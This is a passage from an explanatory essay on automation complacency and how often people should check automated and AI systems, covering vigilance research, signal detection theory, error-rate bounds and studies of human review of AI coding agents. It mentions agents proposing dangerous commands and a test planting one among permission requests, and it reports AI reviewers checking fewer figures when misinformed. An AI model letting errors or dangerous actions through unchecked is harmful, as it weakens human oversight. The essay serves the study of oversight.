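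In the experiment with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. Participants were then asked which readings they had opened and what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened everything, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 people who caught the error, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

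Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". But participants were questioned after they had made their decision, so some may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. People who caught the error had slower reading times, which favours looking-but-not-seeing, but that result comes from a different experiment. Four people are also too few to estimate how common the problem is.

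It is hard to argue that these four were sensibly saving time, because opening a reading and taking nothing in uses up the few seconds that skipping it would have left for other tasks.

Moray could reply that sampling means taking in the state of a display, so a look that takes in nothing isn't a sample. The four participants would then have sampled too little and would count as complacent after all. This would preserve the definition but make it much harder to apply, because researchers can't directly count how often someone takes in a display's state, as they can glances and mouse clicks.

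### What if each look might miss the failure?

The formulas for the optimal rate assumed that a person who looks during a failure always notices it. Suppose instead that when there are crooked labels to see, the operator of the labelling machine notices them on only half of the looks. A slip then lasts an average of half an interval until the next look, plus one more full interval until the operator notices it. It lasts three times as long as it would if the operator always noticed, so it does three times as much damage at any given rate of looking. If the machine slips once every 200 minutes, the best time between looks falls from two minutes to about 70 seconds.

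An operator who kept looking every two minutes would therefore be eutactic with perfect looks and complacent with poor ones. (This assumes that each look is a fresh chance to notice. An operator who has misread a label once may well misread it again.)

With the cracked jars, poor looks can have the opposite effect. If the sorter misses a cracked jar every 200 minutes, a perfect look is worth £2.50 and costs £1. A worker who notices only 30% of the cracked jars in view gains 75p from each look, which is less than it costs, and should stop looking. As with changes in reliability, the right response depends on what happens to an unnoticed failure.

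### Decline over a watch

Attention may also get worse with time. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals during a watch. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate trace its study to Norman Mackworth, who in 1948 published experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of the hand. Their detection fell after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could restore it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

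Automation should make the problem worse, because good automation rarely fails. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each participant one failure to find in a 30-minute session. When people had several tasks at once, about half detected it. More people detected it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same decline appeared among people who had a simple monitoring task, but not among those who had a single complex one.

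A model with a fixed optimal rate doesn't predict any of this. The failure rate, the response window and the costs were the same in the twenty-fifth minute as in the fifth, so a eutactic monitor who knew them all should have been equally likely to catch the failure at either time.

The participants did not know the failure rate, though, and each minute without a failure was evidence that failures were rare. Suppose someone begins with a hunch about as strong as having seen one failure in ten minutes. After five uneventful minutes, a sensible estimate is one failure every 15 minutes, and after 25, one every 35 minutes. A person who checked less towards the end might simply have learned to expect fewer failures.

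This explanation fits the people with several tasks, who had better uses for their attention than watching a reliable machine. It also fits those with one complex task, who had no other work and so little reason to monitor less. But it doesn't fit the decline in the simple task, where people should have had attention to spare. Boredom seems a more natural explanation there.

### How strong are the limits on attention?

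Benjamin Sharpe, a psychologist at the University of Chichester, and several colleagues have argued that no amount of training or motivation can remove the decline. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) calls perfect vigilance impossible. It cites evidence that attention rises and falls several times a second, that brain networks fluctuate during long tasks, and that even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses.

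Even if perfect vigilance is impossible, people may still monitor at the optimal rate, because that rate doesn't require perfect vigilance. Someone who should look at a gauge every 30 seconds doesn't need unbroken attention. If a failure stays visible for ten seconds, fluctuations in attention within a single second would hardly matter, while a decline over many minutes would matter much more.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, give that decline more weight. They cite a review of occupational studies in which performance deteriorated within five to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Lifeguards' performance declined after as little as five minutes, and experience reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. They suggest that attention may have a biological limit, but acknowledge that the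 evidence is inconclusive, that motivation has a modest effect, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate.

*Mission Impossible?* (Leachman, 2015) describes a study in which Steve Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked 16 airline pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight on a highly automated aircraft. The pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to watch for. When the researchers periodically asked what they were thinking about, the pilots admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half the time. Their monitoring did not get worse the longer they watched, although Casner and Schooler had expected it to.

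The pilots' other cockpit work seems to have kept them from tiring, but it also made them miss some crossings. They sensibly tried to save daydreaming for quiet periods, but they daydreamed in busy ones too. So a person can monitor badly from the start, and an experimenter who tests only for a decline over time would overlook this.

### When should a monitor demand stronger evidence?

Even a monitor who looks carefully has to decide what counts as a failure. A gauge pointer that always moves a little will sometimes drift to one side when nothing is wrong. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, describes how best to decide.

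In the theory, each look gives the observer some evidence for a failure. The evidence is stronger on average when there is a failure, but it can sometimes be just as strong when there isn't one. The observer's sensitivity is *d*′, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with dots. The criterion, *c*, is the strength of evidence above which the observer reports a failure, measured from the midpoint between the averages with and without a failure. An observer with a higher criterion misses more failures but raises fewer false alarms.

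*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the optimal criterion for an ideal observer, who makes the best possible decision from noisy evidence. For someone watching for failures, it is:

*c* = ln(*β*)/*d*′

*β* = [*P*(no failure)/*P*(failure)] × [(*V*(correct rejection) − *V*(false alarm))/(*V*(hit) − *V*(miss))]

*P* is the probability and *V* the value of each outcome. A hit is a failure that the observer reports, and a correct rejection is a normal reading that the observer ignores. *β* is larger when failures are rarer, so the observer should demand more evidence before reporting one. The observer should demand less evidence if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

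We can apply this to the gauges in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment. We assume that a quick glance has a *d*′ of 2 and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm, so *β* equals the odds against a failure. The first three rows of the table are for glances at random moments with the automation off, on at low reliability, and on at high reliability. The last row is for much better automation.

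| Looks with a failure to see | Optimal criterion | Failures reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.55 | 67% | 6% |
| 1 in 9 | 1.04 | 48% | 2% |
| 1 in 30 | 1.68 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |

The percentages are for a single look. With the same eyesight, attention and rate of looking, an ideal observer would go from reporting two thirds of the failures to reporting a quarter of them when automation handled most malfunctions and left fewer to find. This could explain some of the poorer detection under automation in the overlay experiment.

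The reply has limits. If missing a failure is 29 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal criterion in the third row falls to zero and the observer should report 84% of failures. For an aircraft engine, a miss could easily be that much worse than a needless second glance. The calculation also assumes that the observer must decide after one look, but someone who suspects a fault can usually look again. Finally, it predicts that people will detect a larger share of failures at low reliability than at high, which did not happen in the constant groups in 1993.

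A strict criterion also doesn't explain why some participants opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The readings unequivocally contradicted the aid, so *d*′ was very large. If *d*′ was 6 and the chance of a wrong diagnosis was 1 in 22, an ideal observer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have caught the wrong diagnosis more than 99% of the time.

### Stricter judgement, poorer sight or no attention

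A criterion can also become stricter during a watch. People often begin by expecting too many signals and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported the idea that observers gradually match their number of reports to the number of signals, which is called probability matching. The vigilance decrement could then be partly a sensible correction of an initial overestimate.

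Probability matching isn't necessarily optimal, though. In the table's third row, the ideal observer reports a failure on about 1.2% of looks, although one is present on 3.3%. Someone who reported failures as often as they were present would do so too readily if misses and false alarms were equally bad, and not readily enough if misses were much worse.

The alternative is that people lose sensitivity and find it harder to tell failures from normal readings. An optimal criterion can't explain this loss, because the formula takes *d*′ as given. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate can fall for either reason, so researchers need to look at false alarms as well. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity increases them.

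Observers may also lapse, meaning they stop attending altogether and report nothing. The next table shows how each of the three changes could reduce detection by the same amount for an observer who starts with a *d*′ of 2 and a criterion of zero.

| What changes | Failures reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
| The criterion rises to 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 69% | 31% |
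| The observer lapses 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

In the last row, neither *d*′ nor the criterion changed while the observer was paying attention. But a researcher who applied the usual formulas to that row would find an apparent fall in *d*′ to about 1.6 and an apparent rise in the criterion to about 0.3.

Low false-alarm rates cause a related problem. If observers rarely raise false alarms to begin with and then become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall. The standard calculation can then show a loss of sensitivity even when there was none. Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who made this argument in 2016, had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, such as names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms than names of ordinary objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers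 counted every response, but not when they compared only the targets with the lures.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this design was unsuited to measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, for example, covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can create an artificial decline, but consider it unwarranted to conclude that no vigilance task causes a real one.

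Newer experiments avoid some of these problems by varying the signal's strength and plotting detection against it. A stricter criterion moves the curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending will miss even the strongest signal.

An early experiment with this method found evidence of all three changes. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes of the watch. It found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found evidence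 of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decrement to bias and lapses.

The recent evidence therefore partly supports both sides. A stricter criterion can be rational, but we would have to compare it with the optimal criterion to know. A lapse, which can happen even while a person is looking at the gauge, is closer to what people usually mean by complacency.

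### Does mental effort count as a cost?

A defender of the rational account could reply that attention is tiring and people are right to save it. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports the view that effort and motivation, more than tired senses, lead people to adopt a more conservative criterion for reporting a signal.

Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention when you need*, worked out what an ideal observer would do if using attention carried a penalty. At each moment, their simulated observer chooses an amount of attention, *a*, and gets a reading that is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). With no attention, the reading is right half the time, so it is worthless. It is right 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 98% when *a* is 4. The observer gains by reporting a signal while it lasts and loses by raising a false alarm.

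The best policy never involves constant attention, but its pattern depends on how steeply effort rises with attention. If four units of attention take four times as much effort as one, the observer should ignore the display for a while, check it thoroughly, and repeat this at regular intervals. If four units take 16 times as much effort, thorough checks are too demanding to be routine. The observer should start with a low-effort, unreliable glance and look more closely only if it suggests a signal.

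A researcher could easily mistake the gaps between thorough checks for lapses of attention, and a low-effort glance that missed a signal for looking without seeing. Matthew and colleagues argue that attention that is poor for detection can still be the best compromise between detection and effort.

But their model doesn't by itself explain a decline over a watch. While there is no signal, an observer who checks thoroughly does so at a constant interval, provided that attention stays equally demanding and signals stay equally frequent. For performance to decline, attention would have to become more demanding over time, or the observer would have to learn that signals were rarer than expected. The first is plausible, since a break helped Mackworth's participants. Sharpe and Tyndall discuss a theory that the mind continually compares the benefits of staying on a task with those of doing something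 else.

Researchers who infer the effort of attention from behaviour risk circular reasoning, as they do with the effort of an eye movement. They could avoid this by estimating that effort in one session and using the estimate to predict behaviour in another with much larger rewards. If people hold back attention because it isn't worth the effort, a large enough reward should restore most of the detection they lose late in a watch. If they have reached a biological limit, it should make little difference. Mackworth's failure to help people by urging them to concentrate is weak evidence for a limit, because urging doesn't reward them for the effort.

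Sharpe and colleagues expect motivation to help only a little, so they recommend changing the work, such as by rotating people between tasks and limiting how long anyone monitors without a break. They attribute a tired operator's misses on a badly designed display primarily to the system's design, because designers ask for more attention than people can give. Moray and Inagaki also held designers responsible, but for a different reason.

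## Can an optimal rate be worked out for real systems?

To judge whether someone monitors a real system too little, we need to know how fast its state can change, how often it fails, how much effort each check takes, and how much harm a missed problem does. Experimenters can set most of these values, but a hospital or an airline has to estimate them.

### How fast does the display change?

Parasuraman and Manzey objected that bandwidth is hard to measure for most displays in real workplaces. Senders knew the bandwidth of his dials because he had chosen the signals that drove them. An engineer in a hospital would have to calculate it from a recorded signal, and the result would depend on what was happening during the recording. A patient's blood pressure may drift slowly for most of an operation and then collapse within a minute if the patient starts to bleed. A sampling rate based on the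 quiet hours would have the anaesthetist look far too rarely to catch the collapse, while one based on the emergency would require watching the display almost constantly.

Bandwidth doesn't help with some of the things people check. An AI-drafted letter, for example, doesn't change while someone reads it. The reader instead needs to know how likely the letter is to contain a mistake.

### What does a clean record prove?

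Suppose a clerk compares an AI system's transcriptions of handwritten forms with the originals and finds no mistakes in 300 forms. If the system made a mistake on 1% of forms, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

After *n* independent checks with no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

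| Clean checks in a row | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The same rule works for machines that run continuously. If a machine has run for *H* hours without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*H* failures an hour.

Suppose a new labelling machine has run for 6,000 minutes without slipping, so it could still slip as often as once every 2,000 minutes. At the earlier prices of £1 a look and £100 for each minute of crooked labels, an operator who assumes the worst should look every 6.3 minutes. If the machine really slips once every 20,000 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and the cautious operator wastes about 7p a minute. But if it slips once every 2,000 minutes, an operator who looks only every 20 minutes wastes about 23p a minute, so with this machine it is safer to guess too high a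 failure rate than too low a one.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk notices only half of them, 300 clean forms count as 150 perfect checks, and the error rate could be as high as 2%. The checks must also be independent. If all 300 forms came from one person with neat handwriting, the clerk would learn little about how well the system handles other people's handwriting.

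*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to plan random audits of whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If 25% of audits would find a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% would, the same assurance takes about 460 audits. The calculation doesn't show how many audits would be worth their cost.

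### Looking in order to learn

A look can catch a failure, and it also gives the monitor evidence about how often failures happen. Looking can therefore be worthwhile even when the current estimate of the failure rate suggests it isn't.

Suppose the jar factory installs a new sorter. The worker thinks there is a 90% chance that it is good, missing one cracked jar every 5,000 minutes, and a 10% chance that it is bad, missing one every 100. As before, a look costs £1, a jar stays in view for a minute, and a missed jar costs £500. On average, a look is worth 59p, so a worker who considered only the next jar would never look.

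Now suppose the worker watches for 100 minutes, then continues only if a cracked jar has gone past. The trial costs £100 and saves £59 worth of jars on average, a net loss of £41. But there is about a 6% chance that the sorter is bad and the worker finds out. Watching a bad sorter saves £4 a minute after the cost of looking, or £39,600 over the next 9,900 minutes. The plan gains about £2,300 on average, even allowing for the chance that a good sorter misses a jar during the trial and the worker keeps watching it needlessly.

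An experimenter who calculated the optimal rate from the worker's current estimate would call this worker sceptical, although watching for a while is the better policy. The extra looks are worth less if the factory plans to scrap the sorter next week, because there is less time to use what the worker learns. They are also worth less after months of evidence, unless the failure rate may have changed. A worker who stops looking completely cannot notice such a change, so a few spot checks may be worth keeping even when the chance of catching a jar doesn't justify any of them.

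### Who pays for a look, and who pays for a miss?

An employer can time a check with a stopwatch. The harm from a miss is harder to estimate, because serious failures are rare and people disagree about how much money an injury is worth. Even if everyone agreed on the figures, the person who makes the effort to check may not be the one harmed by a miss.

Suppose a freelancer checks AI translations of medicine leaflets for a publisher. A proper check finds any mistake, but it takes ten minutes, which the freelancer values at £4. One translation in 500 gives a dangerous dose. Missing one would lose the freelancer £200 in fees and cause patients an average of £100,000 of harm. A check is therefore worth only 40p (£200/500) to the freelancer, whose best policy is to sign off every leaflet unread. But since each check is worth £200 to patients, the best policy for them is to have every leaflet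 checked.

As with the night worker at the chemical plant, whether the freelancer is complacent depends on whose costs we count. We should use the patients' costs to judge whether patients are safe, and the freelancer's to predict or change what the freelancer does. The publisher could make checking worthwhile for the freelancer by charging more than £2,000 for each dangerous mistake, or more than £4,000 if only half of the mistakes were discovered.

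*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a general model. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result, while the employer gains and loses different amounts from success and failure than the worker does. Even a worker with accurate beliefs and no bias may delegate too much and check too little for the employer's purposes. A tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can also lead them to work in very different ways. An employer who saw one of them stop checking might suspect carelessness when the worker was responding to the incentives.

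In software development, the person who saves time by using AI is often not the person who checks the result. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, which others can review before it goes in. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests that AI had largely written. Most of what the practitioners wanted required effort from the contributor. They were willing to review such a request if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, came with evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped. Each review then takes more effort, so a reviewer who weighs only effort against benefit may look less at the code that its author has checked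 least.

### A standard without a rate

Driving researchers have tried to avoid some of these problems by asking what information a person needs instead of how often they should look. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute call their theory Minimum Required Attention. Under it, a driver is attentive if they get all the information the situation requires in time to use it.

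*Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the theory with a driver about to go straight across a main road. The driver must check for traffic from the right and from the left after the junction comes into clear view and before the car enters it. Seeing that the road is empty counts as getting the information. Drivers who meet these requirements can look wherever they like the rest of the time.

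Suppose one driver checks both directions and also glances at a shop window, while another stares straight ahead and never looks left. A system that measures how long drivers look away from the road ahead would rate the second driver as more attentive, but under Minimum Required Attention only the first driver is attentive.

Researchers can use this standard to judge complacency without knowing how often cars come from the left or how bad a crash would be, because traffic rules and road layout largely determine what the driver must check. They can also set the requirements before anything goes wrong, so a driver who never looked left was inattentive even if the road was empty.

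However, Minimum Required Attention has the same drawbacks as the verification benchmark in the life-support experiments. It can't identify a sceptical driver, and it doesn't account for probabilities or costs, so a driver who skips a check that would reveal a car once in ten years is rated just as inattentive as a driver who skips one that would reveal a car every minute.

It is also hard to tell whether a driver has met the standard, because an eye tracker can't detect peripheral vision or lapses of attention. Ahlström and colleagues acknowledged that there is no straightforward way to determine when a driver has looked enough. At a junction, the need to check begins and ends at fixed points, but the car in front could brake at any moment, so a single look at it isn't enough.

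Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström (2020), in *On the Difference Between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, tried to find out how much drivers need to look ahead. Experienced drivers wore glasses that went black when they pressed a switch, and drove along a Swedish motorway with a safety driver beside them. They were asked to block their vision as often as they could without endangering anyone. The 22 drivers in the analysis did so 4,234 times, on average for three times as long as a normal glance away from the road ahead. How long they kept the glasses black varied with the manoeuvre and how close other traffic was, so a single optimal rate for motorway driving would be misleading.

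But the drivers chose when to look again, so the results measure how often they *felt* they needed to look. A complacent driver would keep the glasses black for too long and make the necessary rate seem lower than it is. There may also be a bias in the other direction. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* describes a study in which drivers looked again after using, on average, only about 40% of the time they had before the car would leave its lane. They may have been keeping a sensible safety margin or looking more than they needed to. According to the review, there is no objective benchmark for how much visual capacity a driver has to spare.

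Engineers have to set a sampling rate again when they turn the theory into a warning system. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* describes an algorithm that keeps a separate buffer for each place the driver needs to look, such as the windscreen and the mirrors. A buffer fills while the driver looks at that place and runs down while they look elsewhere. If any buffer runs empty, the system classifies the driver as inattentive. If a full mirror buffer took 20 seconds to run down, the driver would have to look at the mirror at least every 20 seconds. Engineers can make the buffers run down faster near a slip road, but they still have to decide how much faster, which is the problem the theory had set aside.

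### How much should people check AI output?

People who check an AI system's work have to decide how thoroughly to check as well as how often. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out the best amount of time to spend checking an AI draft for a single serious error. Lijo assumes that if there is an error, every extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding it. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later.

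The worker should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an error they haven't found falls to *κ*/(*c* − *R*). Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error, *c* is the loss from a missed error, measured in time, and *R* is the time it takes to fix one. With Lijo's numbers, this is 5/590, or about 0.85%. We can use the model to calculate what the worker should do with AI systems of different quality.

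| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker's detection rate should fall from 92% to 15%. An experimenter who saw only the detection rate might diagnose severe complacency, although the worker would be checking optimally throughout and letting through no more wrong drafts than before.

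The worker doesn't know the AI's error rate in advance, though. By the 3/*n* rule, the worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row thoroughly, and find them all correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85% and the checking could stop. Lijo's numbers are illustrative, and a firm would have to measure its own. The 600 minutes, which other people may end up losing, would be especially hard to estimate.

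Lijo also tested how much a wrong belief about the error rate matters, using AI reviewers instead of people. Some reviewers were told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. They checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than reviewers who were told the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the others let none through. People might react less strongly to being told a wrong rate.

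### Fact-checkers who saved effort but trusted too little

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a more complicated result from an experiment in which 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw 30 statements, each with an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true. These estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

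They took roughly 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when it put the chance at 50%. Some reduction was sensible, even though it looks like complacency, because an accurate and confident AI leaves less for a person to find out.

Participants overruled the AI too often, the opposite of what we would expect if they had relied on it too much. When it rated a statement as less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, they would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues traced the excessive overruling almost entirely to overconfidence in what participants had found out for themselves, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The loss of accuracy from reduced effort was modest by comparison.

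The researchers also calculated that accuracy would be highest if the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with its estimate available. In a second experiment, this arrangement got 74.9% of answers right, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help. This optimum specifies which statements people should judge, but not how long they should spend on each or how often they should audit the AI's own decisions. It also doesn't account for the value of fact-checkers' time, only accuracy.

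### How often do people review AI agents' work?

Data from real software projects show how much review takes place, but not how much would be worthwhile. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people helped review only about 16%.

These figures seem less alarming when compared with those for human work. Where Duma and colleagues could compare the two within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by humans. The low overall figure may therefore partly reflect projects that review very little of anything. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. A developer may also have read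 the code carefully before submitting it, even if no review was recorded.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands but rejected 39% of its plans. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

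Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, with a rate of about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This is better evidence of poor checking, because the experimenters knew that the right answer was no. However, the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files could be harmed, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone whose company's database was at risk. Anthropic published the results in an announcement that an automated check would replace most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that human review worked badly.

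Neither Duma and colleagues nor Anthropic calculated an optimal amount of review. A rough calculation for permission requests is fairly simple. Suppose it takes five seconds to read a request properly, and a dangerous command would take two hours to undo. Reading every request is then worthwhile if more than one in 1,440 is dangerous. To apply this to real users, we would need to know how often the agent proposes dangerous commands and how much damage they do, as well as how often users approve requests.

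### When an old record stops counting

A failure rate describes a particular system doing a particular kind of work. Suppose an accountant has checked 3,000 invoices that an AI system summarised and found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. The supplier then replaces the underlying model. If there is a 5% chance that the new model gets one invoice in 20 wrong, the accountant should expect an error rate of at least 0.25%, however good the old record was.

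The accountant should therefore check more after an update and then cut back if all goes well. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new model is the bad kind, and that otherwise it is as good as the old one. Then 60 clean checks in a row would reduce that chance to about 0.3%. If a supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the accountant has no cue to check more.

A new kind of task can have the same effect even without an update. For example, the 3,000 invoices might all have been in English, and the firm then takes on a client whose invoices are handwritten in Polish. The old record still applies to the English invoices, so the accountant could focus checks on the Polish ones instead of checking everything more often.

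An update can also change which work people should check. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and later recalculated the optimum for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With the newer model, people should still judge some statements, but far fewer, and the best arrangement was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers needed only the new model's estimates, not a new experiment with people, because they already knew how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence.

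A firm could do something similar by keeping a few hundred old cases with known answers and running every new model on them before using it. The firm would then have a new upper bound within hours instead of months, but only for the kinds of work the old cases cover.
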